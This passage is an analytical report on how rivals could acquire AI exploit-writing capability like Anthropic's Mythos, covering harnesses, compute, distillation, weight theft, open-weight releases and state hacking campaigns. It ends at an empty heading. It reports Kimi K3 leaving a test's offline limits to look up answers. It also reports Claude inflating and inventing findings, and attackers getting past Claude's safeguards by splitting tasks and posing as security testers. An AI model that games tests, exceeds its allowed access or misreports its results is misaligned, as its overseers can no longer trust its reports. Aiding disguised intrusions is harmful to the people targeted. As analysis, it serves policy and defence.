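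clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. It did turn up the FreeBSD flaw, but buried under false positives. A cheap model can look everywhere, but then somebody has to sort through what it finds. In Fort's case that was an expert with better models to help him, so his $100 leaves out the most valuable part of the work.

AISLE sells a system of this kind, which gives Fort a reason to play down the model. But the company's system had found serious flaws before Mythos existed. Hindustan Times' *How AI hackers will shake up cyber-security* reports that an OpenSSL update in January fixed a dozen of them.

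Riegler and colleagues tried to measure how much of a system's success comes from its model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, and had several copies of a tiny model (1.2 billion parameters) look for them. The full system also searched the code for suspicious patterns, ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared, and watched for memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. When the researchers removed the parts they had made by hand, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it did point to the right line of code for two of them.

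Conventional software and human preparation produced nearly all of the gap between nine and zero, so the gap doesn't prove that the harness matters most. Pattern matching and the prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws. Another component also found the only flaw credited to the model. The researchers had tuned the system to these nine flaws over five versions, so it would probably do much worse on another program. They don't claim that systems matter more than models, since they never tried a larger model.

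AgentFlow, a project Riegler and colleagues cite, is better evidence of what a harness can add. The same model passed between 20% and 80% of a set of 89 general terminal tasks, depending on which published harness it used. AgentFlow also searches for better harnesses automatically. Using an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a real web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search used 192 processors for a week, so the project partly replaced expert design with computing power.

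### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

The value of a better model depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the disagreement over Mythos came from confusing two versions. Several early tests used an unfinished version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners was much stronger.

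Anthropic's best-known exploit figure, Mythos Preview's 181 working exploits, shows that the model could repeatedly exploit two good flaws, but it greatly overstates how many flaws the model could fully exploit. According to the model's system card, transcribed online as *Section 3*, nearly all the successful attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine used the same two bugs. Epoch AI doesn't mention this. The model achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts, which matches the 181 exploits if there were 250 attempts. Without those two bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%, which would mean 11 exploits over the same number of attempts. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6.

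A broader test suggests that the advance was real and didn't depend on two convenient bugs in one browser. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched projects.

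Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data transfer tool whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code. When the internet company Cloudflare tried other leading models in the same harness as Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs. However, the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 when both had to work from source code alone, according to the penetration tester's essay.

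In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin concludes from the number of security fixes at Mozilla, which develops Firefox, that the harness and the model each made a large difference. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) puts the number at 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. It rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, when Mozilla was handling reports from Anthropic and building its own harness around Opus 4.6. In April, with Mythos Preview, it reached 423. The two effects are hard to separate in the monthly totals, because Mozilla kept improving its harness and may have searched harder in April.

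Mozilla's account also shows that outsiders would have to build much of a working system themselves. Its engineers had to fit the system to Firefox's own code, tools and procedures, although they could easily swap in a new model once the rest was in place. People helped decide which parts of the browser to search, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. An attacker can skip the repairs but still has to know where to look and which flaws are worth exploiting.

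A rival can therefore find many flaws with a modest model, a good harness and enough people to review the results. None of these tests shows that a harness can make a weak model write complex exploits reliably. A rival still seems to need a model close to the leading ones to do that.

### Tulongfeng

The Chinese security company 360 is trying to make up for a weaker model. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, put the gap between the top Chinese and Western models at 20% to 30%, but did not say how he measured this. He argued that China could not wait for its models to catch up before looking for vulnerabilities, and presented Tulongfeng as a way to start immediately.

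Tulongfeng divides the work among a "swarm" of specialised agents, according to Red Hot Cyber. The system first works out which parts of a target are most exposed. 360 built it using 20 years of experience investigating attacks and a large database of malicious software. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the company is relying on its playbook and harness. Few AI developers have as much security experience.

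The design is plausible, but almost all the evidence for its results comes from 360 itself. In April, the company said an AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown vulnerabilities, including some in Microsoft Office (Insurance Journal, *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*, 2026). By June, it claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432. According to Quartz (2026), 360 said Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of these, but Reuters could not verify the company's claims.

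The confirmed flaws make up about 3% of the total. The other 97% may also be real, since the authorities may not have checked them. But a count of flaws doesn't show how serious they are, how much of the work people did, or whether Tulongfeng can write exploits. In April, SecurityWeek reported that an analyst named Benincasa thought 360's earlier claims suggested it could find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. That may well be right, given how far Fort got with much smaller models. But finding vulnerabilities would not by itself give 360 the capability that set Mythos Preview apart, which was writing exploits.

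### Computing power

A rival that needs a stronger model has to train one, and the main constraint is computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they treat as the standard unit for this work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs up to 180 megawatts of electricity. The rival must also pay for failed experiments and the staff who learn from them.

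Since October 2022, the United States has tried to make this harder for China by tightening controls on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A wider scheme from January 2025 would have capped the computing power that most other countries could import, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 before its main obligations took effect.

Chip controls have not stopped Chinese firms from training strong models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the allegations that Moonshot used smuggled chips and copied another model's outputs are true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what a Chinese firm can do on its own. ByteDance reportedly plans to build a model close to Mythos in size, which suggests that it expects to get enough chips for at least one training run on that scale. Size alone would not make such a model good at writing exploits, as Kimi K3 showed.

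A chip shortage also slows reinforcement learning, the part of training that probably matters most for exploits. The model has to make a huge number of attempts, many of them long, on chips that would otherwise serve customers. A firm with few chips can train a large model and still be unable to give it enough practice.

Running a finished model against a few targets costs much less than training one. A billion-dollar training budget would pay for more than 800 searches like OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a state that already has a strong model from using it on a short list of important programs. They are a much bigger obstacle for a firm that wants to offer the model to millions of customers, or for a country that wants to check all the software it depends on.

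The computing power required also becomes less of an obstacle over time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model equal to Mythos Preview would need only an eighth as much computing power in April 2028 as in April 2026. If the original training run cost a hypothetical $400 million, the later one would cost about $50 million even if chips became no cheaper. The eight-month estimate comes from research on language models in general, and exploit writing may not follow the same trend. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. The leading developers will have better models by then, but unpatched software will be as vulnerable to last year's model as it was when that model was new.

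### Middle powers

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski find no other state on a credible path to building such models independently. They cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all of the top 50 models come from those two countries. None are from Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models.

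Mistral faces similar chip prices to its American competitors, but industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. Colossus 2, a single American data centre, already has about 550,000. In a joint statement in July, Mistral, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They wanted to keep open-weight models available, which would help European defenders whether or not Mistral catches up.

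Heavy spending alone hasn't freed states from foreign suppliers either. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight models, Falcon. But it still relies on American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70% of the national AI projects in the index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that built a hacking toolkit on such a project would depend on a supplier that could cut it off or ask what it was doing.

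Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to run existing models on computers they control. They estimate this would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to national needs would add only a few million. They recommend this mainly for defence and public services, but the same computers could run an offensive harness.

### The scarcest component

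China's scarcest component is computing power. Its developers can train strong coding models, its security companies have long experience, and the measured lag of a few months suggests that its researchers know most of what they need. More chips would let it train and test more models at once and use them more widely. The United States has plenty of every component, though private firms own much of it.

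A small state's first obstacle is getting a model. It can't train one at the leaders' pace, and even matching last year's model would take a research team that few small states could recruit. If it uses someone else's model, expert judgement becomes the scarcest component. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training used Mythos Preview to get working exploits overnight, so a very strong model can replace some of that expertise. With a weaker model, a state needs people like those at AISLE or 360, who can build the harness, discard false alarms and recognise the few flaws worth pursuing.

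Firms face different obstacles depending on what they already sell. A large AI developer such as ByteDance can hire security experts and build a harness far more easily than it can get another 100,000 chips. A security company such as 360 already has the expertise but lacks a model strong enough to turn the flaws it finds into exploits.

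## Copying, stealing and downloading

A follower that lacks a strong model can also use somebody else's. It can get the whole model by stealing the parameters, or by downloading them if the developer has published them. It can also train its own model on the stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the skills, or use the model through an unauthorized account until the developer ends that access.

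### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The developer needs a capable student to start with and enough chips to train it, but not access to the teacher's parameters.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, shows that the practice has become common. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was that the result of one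 expensive query could be reused many times.

Distillation isn't illegal, and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

A teacher model can help train a student model in ways other than supplying answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude to grade answers and to write tasks for reinforcement learning. By practising on such tasks, a student model can learn things that the teacher model never demonstrated.

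### The accusations and the replies

In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and details that matched senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

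Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made a larger accusation on 10 June, when it wrote to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the letter described distillation as a way for China to reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Alibaba denied the allegation, according to Business Standard. In September, Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories (Internazionale's *Anthropic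 disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a 23 April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused mostly Chinese actors of copying American models. On 22 July, he wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he published no evidence.

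A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded" (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). Five days later, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models came out too soon after the American ones to be copies.

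Its point about timing has some force for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total. Training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch takes much longer than that. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could have affected only the last stage of training. Using them at that stage would still be worthwhile, and MiniMax's quick switch in February suggests that a developer can exploit a new model almost immediately.

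In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and repeats that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable data.

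The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but their advisory contains at least one doubtful date. It says DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group to people connected with Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. It also relays a claim from The Information's unnamed sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models heavily on GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published technical records that would confirm that claim.

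Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American models, and some of their researchers have published papers about doing it. The claims about fraudulent accounts and the size of the campaigns come only from the companies that were copied and from the US government. Anthropic's conclusions should be treated with some caution because it competes with the firms it accuses and cites their conduct in arguing for tighter chip controls, but no other party could have seen the traffic to its service.

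A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Business Standard reported that the research firm IDC has warned against treating an open model's strong performance as proof of improper copying.

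### Whether exploit skill survives copying

Exploit writing should be harder to copy than everyday coding. Ordinary programming tasks seldom call for an exploit, so someone who copies a model by collecting its answers about coding gets few examples. If they ask for exploits directly, the developer can refuse or substitute a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable. Fable's filters treat requests that look like distillation the same way. Writing an exploit also takes a long series of guesses, tests and corrections, and a developer that hides its model's reasoning hides much of that work.

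When a student model copies a teacher model, small losses in accuracy matter more on long tasks. Suppose an exploit takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60% of its attempts, while a student that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8%. On a two-step task, they would succeed 98% and 90% of the time. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so this example exaggerates the gap, but a student could still look almost as good as its teacher on short tests and be far worse at exploits.

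A State Department cable from April, quoted by The Standard, similarly claimed that distilled models in general appear comparable on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". The Reuters review also concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills but not a leading model's full capabilities.

Kimi K3 fits this pattern. Moonshot ranked it behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in overall capability, yet it completed no browser exploits in the July tests. But distillation isn't the only possible explanation. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports suspicions that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests, which would also produce high general scores and disappointing results elsewhere. Moonshot admitted that users would notice a gap between Kimi K3 and the two American models.

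A student model's skills also depend on what its teacher model can do. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which relays a report by The Hacker News. Opus 4.6 had almost no exploit skill, so even a very large number of its answers could teach a student little about exploits.

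Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The three American agencies' list of skills for Moonshot includes software engineering and mathematics but not exploit writing.

This weakens the claim that distillation was about to give China a copy of Mythos, but the letter to the Senate claimed only that distillation would help China reach that level sooner, which is plausible. A developer could use Claude's answers to improve its own model's general coding, then train that model on its own exploit tasks. The second step doesn't require another model's answers because a computer can check the results.

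GLM-5.3 is the hardest case to interpret. The agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of having distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. GPT-5.5 could write browser exploits, so if the accusation is true, GLM-5.3 may have acquired some of that skill through distillation. But GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview, probably did better than GPT-5.5, and a model rarely surpasses another just by imitating it. Most of its exploit skill more likely came from Z.ai's own training, which may have built on coding ability already improved by the outputs of American models.

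A developer distilling a model can collect millions of its answers within weeks. The company whose model is being copied can see this activity, because every exchange passes through its service. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data copiers could harvest by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Unnamed sources said this had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards copying OpenAI's models.

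### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights (its parameters) avoids this problem of partial copying, because the weights contain everything the model learned, including how to write exploits. To run the model, the thief also needs suitable software and knowledge of how the parameters fit together, but not the training data.

Industry estimates reported by the Financial Times put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters. Its files would take up 8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 16 at two, and would fit on a single large hard drive. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals who stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider. A transfer several times that size might set off an alarm at a laboratory that monitors its outgoing traffic, but an employee might avoid the network by copying the files to a drive.

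Stolen weights would come without the filters that the developer runs around the model, and the thief could train away the model's own refusals. The thief would still need a harness and enough chips to run a very large model. It would also have only the version it stole, while the developer kept improving its own. Planning the break-in could take months, but once inside, the thief might need only hours or days to copy the weights.

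*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists protecting the weights among the measures open to developers and refers to a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The RAND report defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. These are amateurs at level 1, opportunistic professionals at level 2, and criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3. A developer at level 4 could probably withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and one at level 5 their highest-priority operations.

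In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying a stricter security standard to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop most criminal groups and other attackers without a state's resources, but it did not cover states that targeted the company specifically. RAND's top two levels are meant for those attackers, which would include a state that wanted a toolkit like Mythos. The announcement came almost a year before Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its newer models.

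None of the American accusations against Chinese firms described here involves stolen weights, but this is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. Distillation leaves a record of millions of exchanges on the victim's own service, while a successful theft might leave very little trace, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Borrowed access

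People can use a closed model without permission and without copying it. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to it. The public learned of this two weeks later, when Bloomberg News reported it on 21 April. It is some comfort that few people were involved, but Anthropic had meant to admit only selected organisations.

Such users get the real model, with all its skills, and don't have to pay for training or chips. But they depend on the developer's service, so the developer can record their requests, block some of them and cut off their access.

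A user with a specific target might need only brief access to find a valuable flaw, which remains useful until someone else discovers and repairs it. Cutting off the user's account does not remove the exploits they have already saved.

Anthropic's misuse records give some idea of how common this is with weaker models. Criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus for hacking. One attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which it credited to their safeguards. But it can report only the misuse it detects, and attackers may have found the older models good enough.

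China may also have asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. The New York Times reported on 12 May that a member of a Chinese think tank had made the request at a conference in Singapore in April, and that Anthropic had refused. American officials thought it almost certain that the Chinese government had approved the request. The Chinese embassy said it knew of no such request and denied that the government was involved.

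The request is weak evidence of how far China had got with its own models, even if Beijing was behind it. Asking takes almost no effort, and a government with a comparable system might still want to examine an American one. Mythos would also have been a poor tool for secret attacks, since Anthropic could have seen what the Chinese users were looking for. Checking China's own software for flaws would have been a more sensible use.

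### Open-weight downloads

A state or criminal group that downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters, as a thief would, without having to break in. The developer can't see the group's requests to the model or cut off its access. Zhang notes that users can disable the filters around such a model, train away its refusals and add harmful capabilities. The two weeks Z.ai spent strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the parameters may therefore have done little to stop a determined attacker.

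Neither governments nor developers can undo a release. When the US government threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, The Next Web observed that sanctions might keep American money away from the company but would not withdraw Kimi K3. The administration also didn't want to ban open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that it defended their development while accusing Moonshot of theft.

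Faults found after release are equally hard to deal with. The American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 had gone online during a security test and looked up the answers, even though the testers meant to keep it offline. It didn't attack any outside system. Business Standard quotes one of the researchers as saying the model lacked the internal guardrails to stop itself from cheating. Moonshot can correct this in a later version, but people who have the current one can keep using it.

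Open-weight models also spread into other companies' products. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that two American companies used Kimi models. Cursor used one to help build its coding agent, and the AI developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. These examples partly support the Chinese ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models, but they don't rebut the charge about fraudulent accounts. Such reuse also means that some of a published model's abilities could survive in other models even if every copy of the original disappeared.

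Downloading is the fastest way to get a model once the developer has published it, but the downloader has to wait until then, so the developer's lag delays the downloader too. The downloader also needs hardware that can run the model. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A state can buy the machines, but a criminal group would probably have to rent them or use a smaller model, and a company that rents out machines may be able to detect some kinds of abuse.

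If ten developers have a dangerous capability and nine withhold it, the tenth can still give it to every state and criminal group on the same day by publishing its model's weights. Distillation makes this more likely, because a developer that could not have built a strong model alone can copy some of a stronger model's skills and then publish the result. Defenders at least know when an open-weight release happens and can test the same model that attackers have. After a theft, they might not know that an attacker has the model, or which version.

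## From a capable model to a state's hacking operations

A state that obtains a strong model can use it to search for vulnerabilities and write exploits. To spy on a foreign ministry, it also needs knowledge of the ministry's network, people to run the intrusion, servers that nobody can trace back to the state, somewhere to test its tools, and new vulnerabilities to replace the ones that defenders patch.

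In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the security researcher Max Smeets argues that these needs put cyber conflict out of reach for many states. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, published the same year, he counted more than 40 states that had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command and at least a dozen more that were planning one. Only a few of them, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively carry out operations, according to Nakayama's (2023) review of the book *No Shortcuts*.

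Smeets divides what a cyber command needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. The people include developers, operators, linguists who can read stolen material and lawyers who can judge whether an operation is allowed. The toolset is the software an operation uses besides exploits, such as programs that keep control of a hacked machine. Infrastructure covers the servers that run an operation and the networks for rehearsing it. Organisational structure determines who picks the targets and how the hackers work with the rest of the government.

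An exploit-generation toolkit supplies one of the five needs in this scheme and part of a second. Smeets treats people as the most important need, and Lawfare's review of the book adds that states may also lag in doctrine, the knowledge of how to use hacking to achieve national aims. Russia's war in Ukraine supports this. Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that even a leading cyber power had struggled to turn its skills into battlefield victories.

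States new to hacking operations can't count on much help from allies either. Smeets warned in *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* that new cyber commands would have to rely on themselves. A state has good reason not to share an exploit, since each additional user makes defenders more likely to notice it.

How much a state needs also depends on how careful it wants to be. Another review, American University's *No Shortcuts*, explains that states with stronger legal and political constraints tend to attack specific targets. That takes detailed knowledge of the target's system, purpose-built tools and precautions against harming bystanders. A government that doesn't mind harming bystanders can skip much of this work.

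Smeets wrote before AI agents could carry out an intrusion. His argument depends heavily on the shortage of skilled people, the problem AI might help with most.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most detailed public account of a state using AI in place of human hackers is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

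The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be security staff testing defences. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen login details on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the start of exploitation, the use of stolen login details and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

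Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but didn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The figure also doesn't measure how much the operators mattered, because the rest of the work would have been wasted if they had picked useless targets or believed everything Claude told them.

Claude's findings needed checking because it often exaggerated them and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

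Apart from Claude, the campaign relied mostly on open-source security tools, and the group's own development work went into connecting them to the model. Anthropic concluded that such attacks could spread quickly, since most of the parts are available to anyone.

Several specialists were sceptical when the account appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses that would let other defenders check whether the group had attacked them. He also thought existing defences could detect the techniques it described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to follow instructions so well when the same models frustrated everyone else. Outsiders can't verify the 80% to 90% figure, though neither objection shows that the campaign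 didn't happen.

Anthropic also describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and there is some evidence that it handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. With AI, the group needed fewer people for each intrusion, but it already had the kind of organisation that Smeets thinks most states lack.

### Which needs AI now reduces

States were quick to use AI to research targets. In late 2025 the Iranian group APT42 used it to look for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A China-based group compiled information on individuals in Pakistan, as ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported, and a North Korean group gathered intelligence on its own targets. In these cases AI sped up ordinary office research. A model can find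 out who works in a ministry's finance department, but it can't find the layout of the ministry's internal network unless someone has published or stolen that information.

North Korea also uses AI to get its operatives hired for remote jobs. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes a survey by the security company TrendAI, which found that operatives applied with altered faces and AI-written CVs and had a model supply answers during technical interviews. Once hired, they could earn money for the regime and access their employer's systems without needing an exploit.

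AI has cut the work of maintaining a toolset even more. Hackers used to write custom malware, use it until security products detected it, and then have to write more. Anthropic describes how a Russian group, GTG-20006, automated this cycle. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had independently described part of the same campaign in July 2026, which makes this account easier to trust than the one about GTG-1002.

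Other Russian-linked malware shows a cruder use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two programs, used against Ukrainian organisations, that were padded with harmless AI-written code to hide their purpose. In one of them, this code checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

AI has made hacking infrastructure easier to manage. The Chinese group APT27 used Google's Gemini model to help write software for managing what was probably a network of relays, which pass traffic through other people's connections to hide where an attack comes from. GTG-20006 had AI register web domains and set up the servers that sent its deceptive emails. In both cases, somebody still had to obtain the machines and connections.

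The clearest evidence on vulnerabilities comes from a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. The group ran Claude around the clock on the software inside network and security appliances. Claude examined the code, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the product in the group's own laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product that organisations install to detect intruders.

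"Possible" zero-days may be false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the group confirmed in total. But a group with a well-built harness and a model weaker than Mythos was already getting usable exploits.

North Korea's APT45 took a less ambitious approach. Google saw it send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI.

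Google's November report gives the name of the patch-reading framework that Laurente-Ticong described as exploit_agent, a program Google found on an exposed test server. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the program compared popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, and wrote and launched exploits without human involvement. Google thinks models are especially good at this because the patch and its release notes show where to look. Google hadn't previously found attackers automating the whole process.

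According to the same report, disclosures of vulnerabilities and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose much less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, and then jumped to 22 in August. A single month is too little to show a trend, and better detection could account for some of the rise. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and at a much greater scale.

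Testing is harder to automate when the target is unusual. GTG-10007 could obtain a commercial appliance's software and run it in a laboratory. A group that wanted to sabotage a power station might need the same industrial equipment the station uses, configured the same way, which a model can't supply.

Stealth also remains a weakness. Google found that the automated frameworks favour speed, generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces. That might not matter to a criminal who steals a database in three hours, but a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year has to avoid detection. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as models improve.

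AI has helped least with organisational structure, and a government that doesn't know what it wants from hacking will not find out by getting a better model. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. TrendAI likewise found no evidence of Russian campaigns running entirely without human supervision.

These companies see only part of what states do. Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated groups may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. So the published cases probably overrepresent groups willing to let an American company see their work.

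### China's vulnerability-reporting rule

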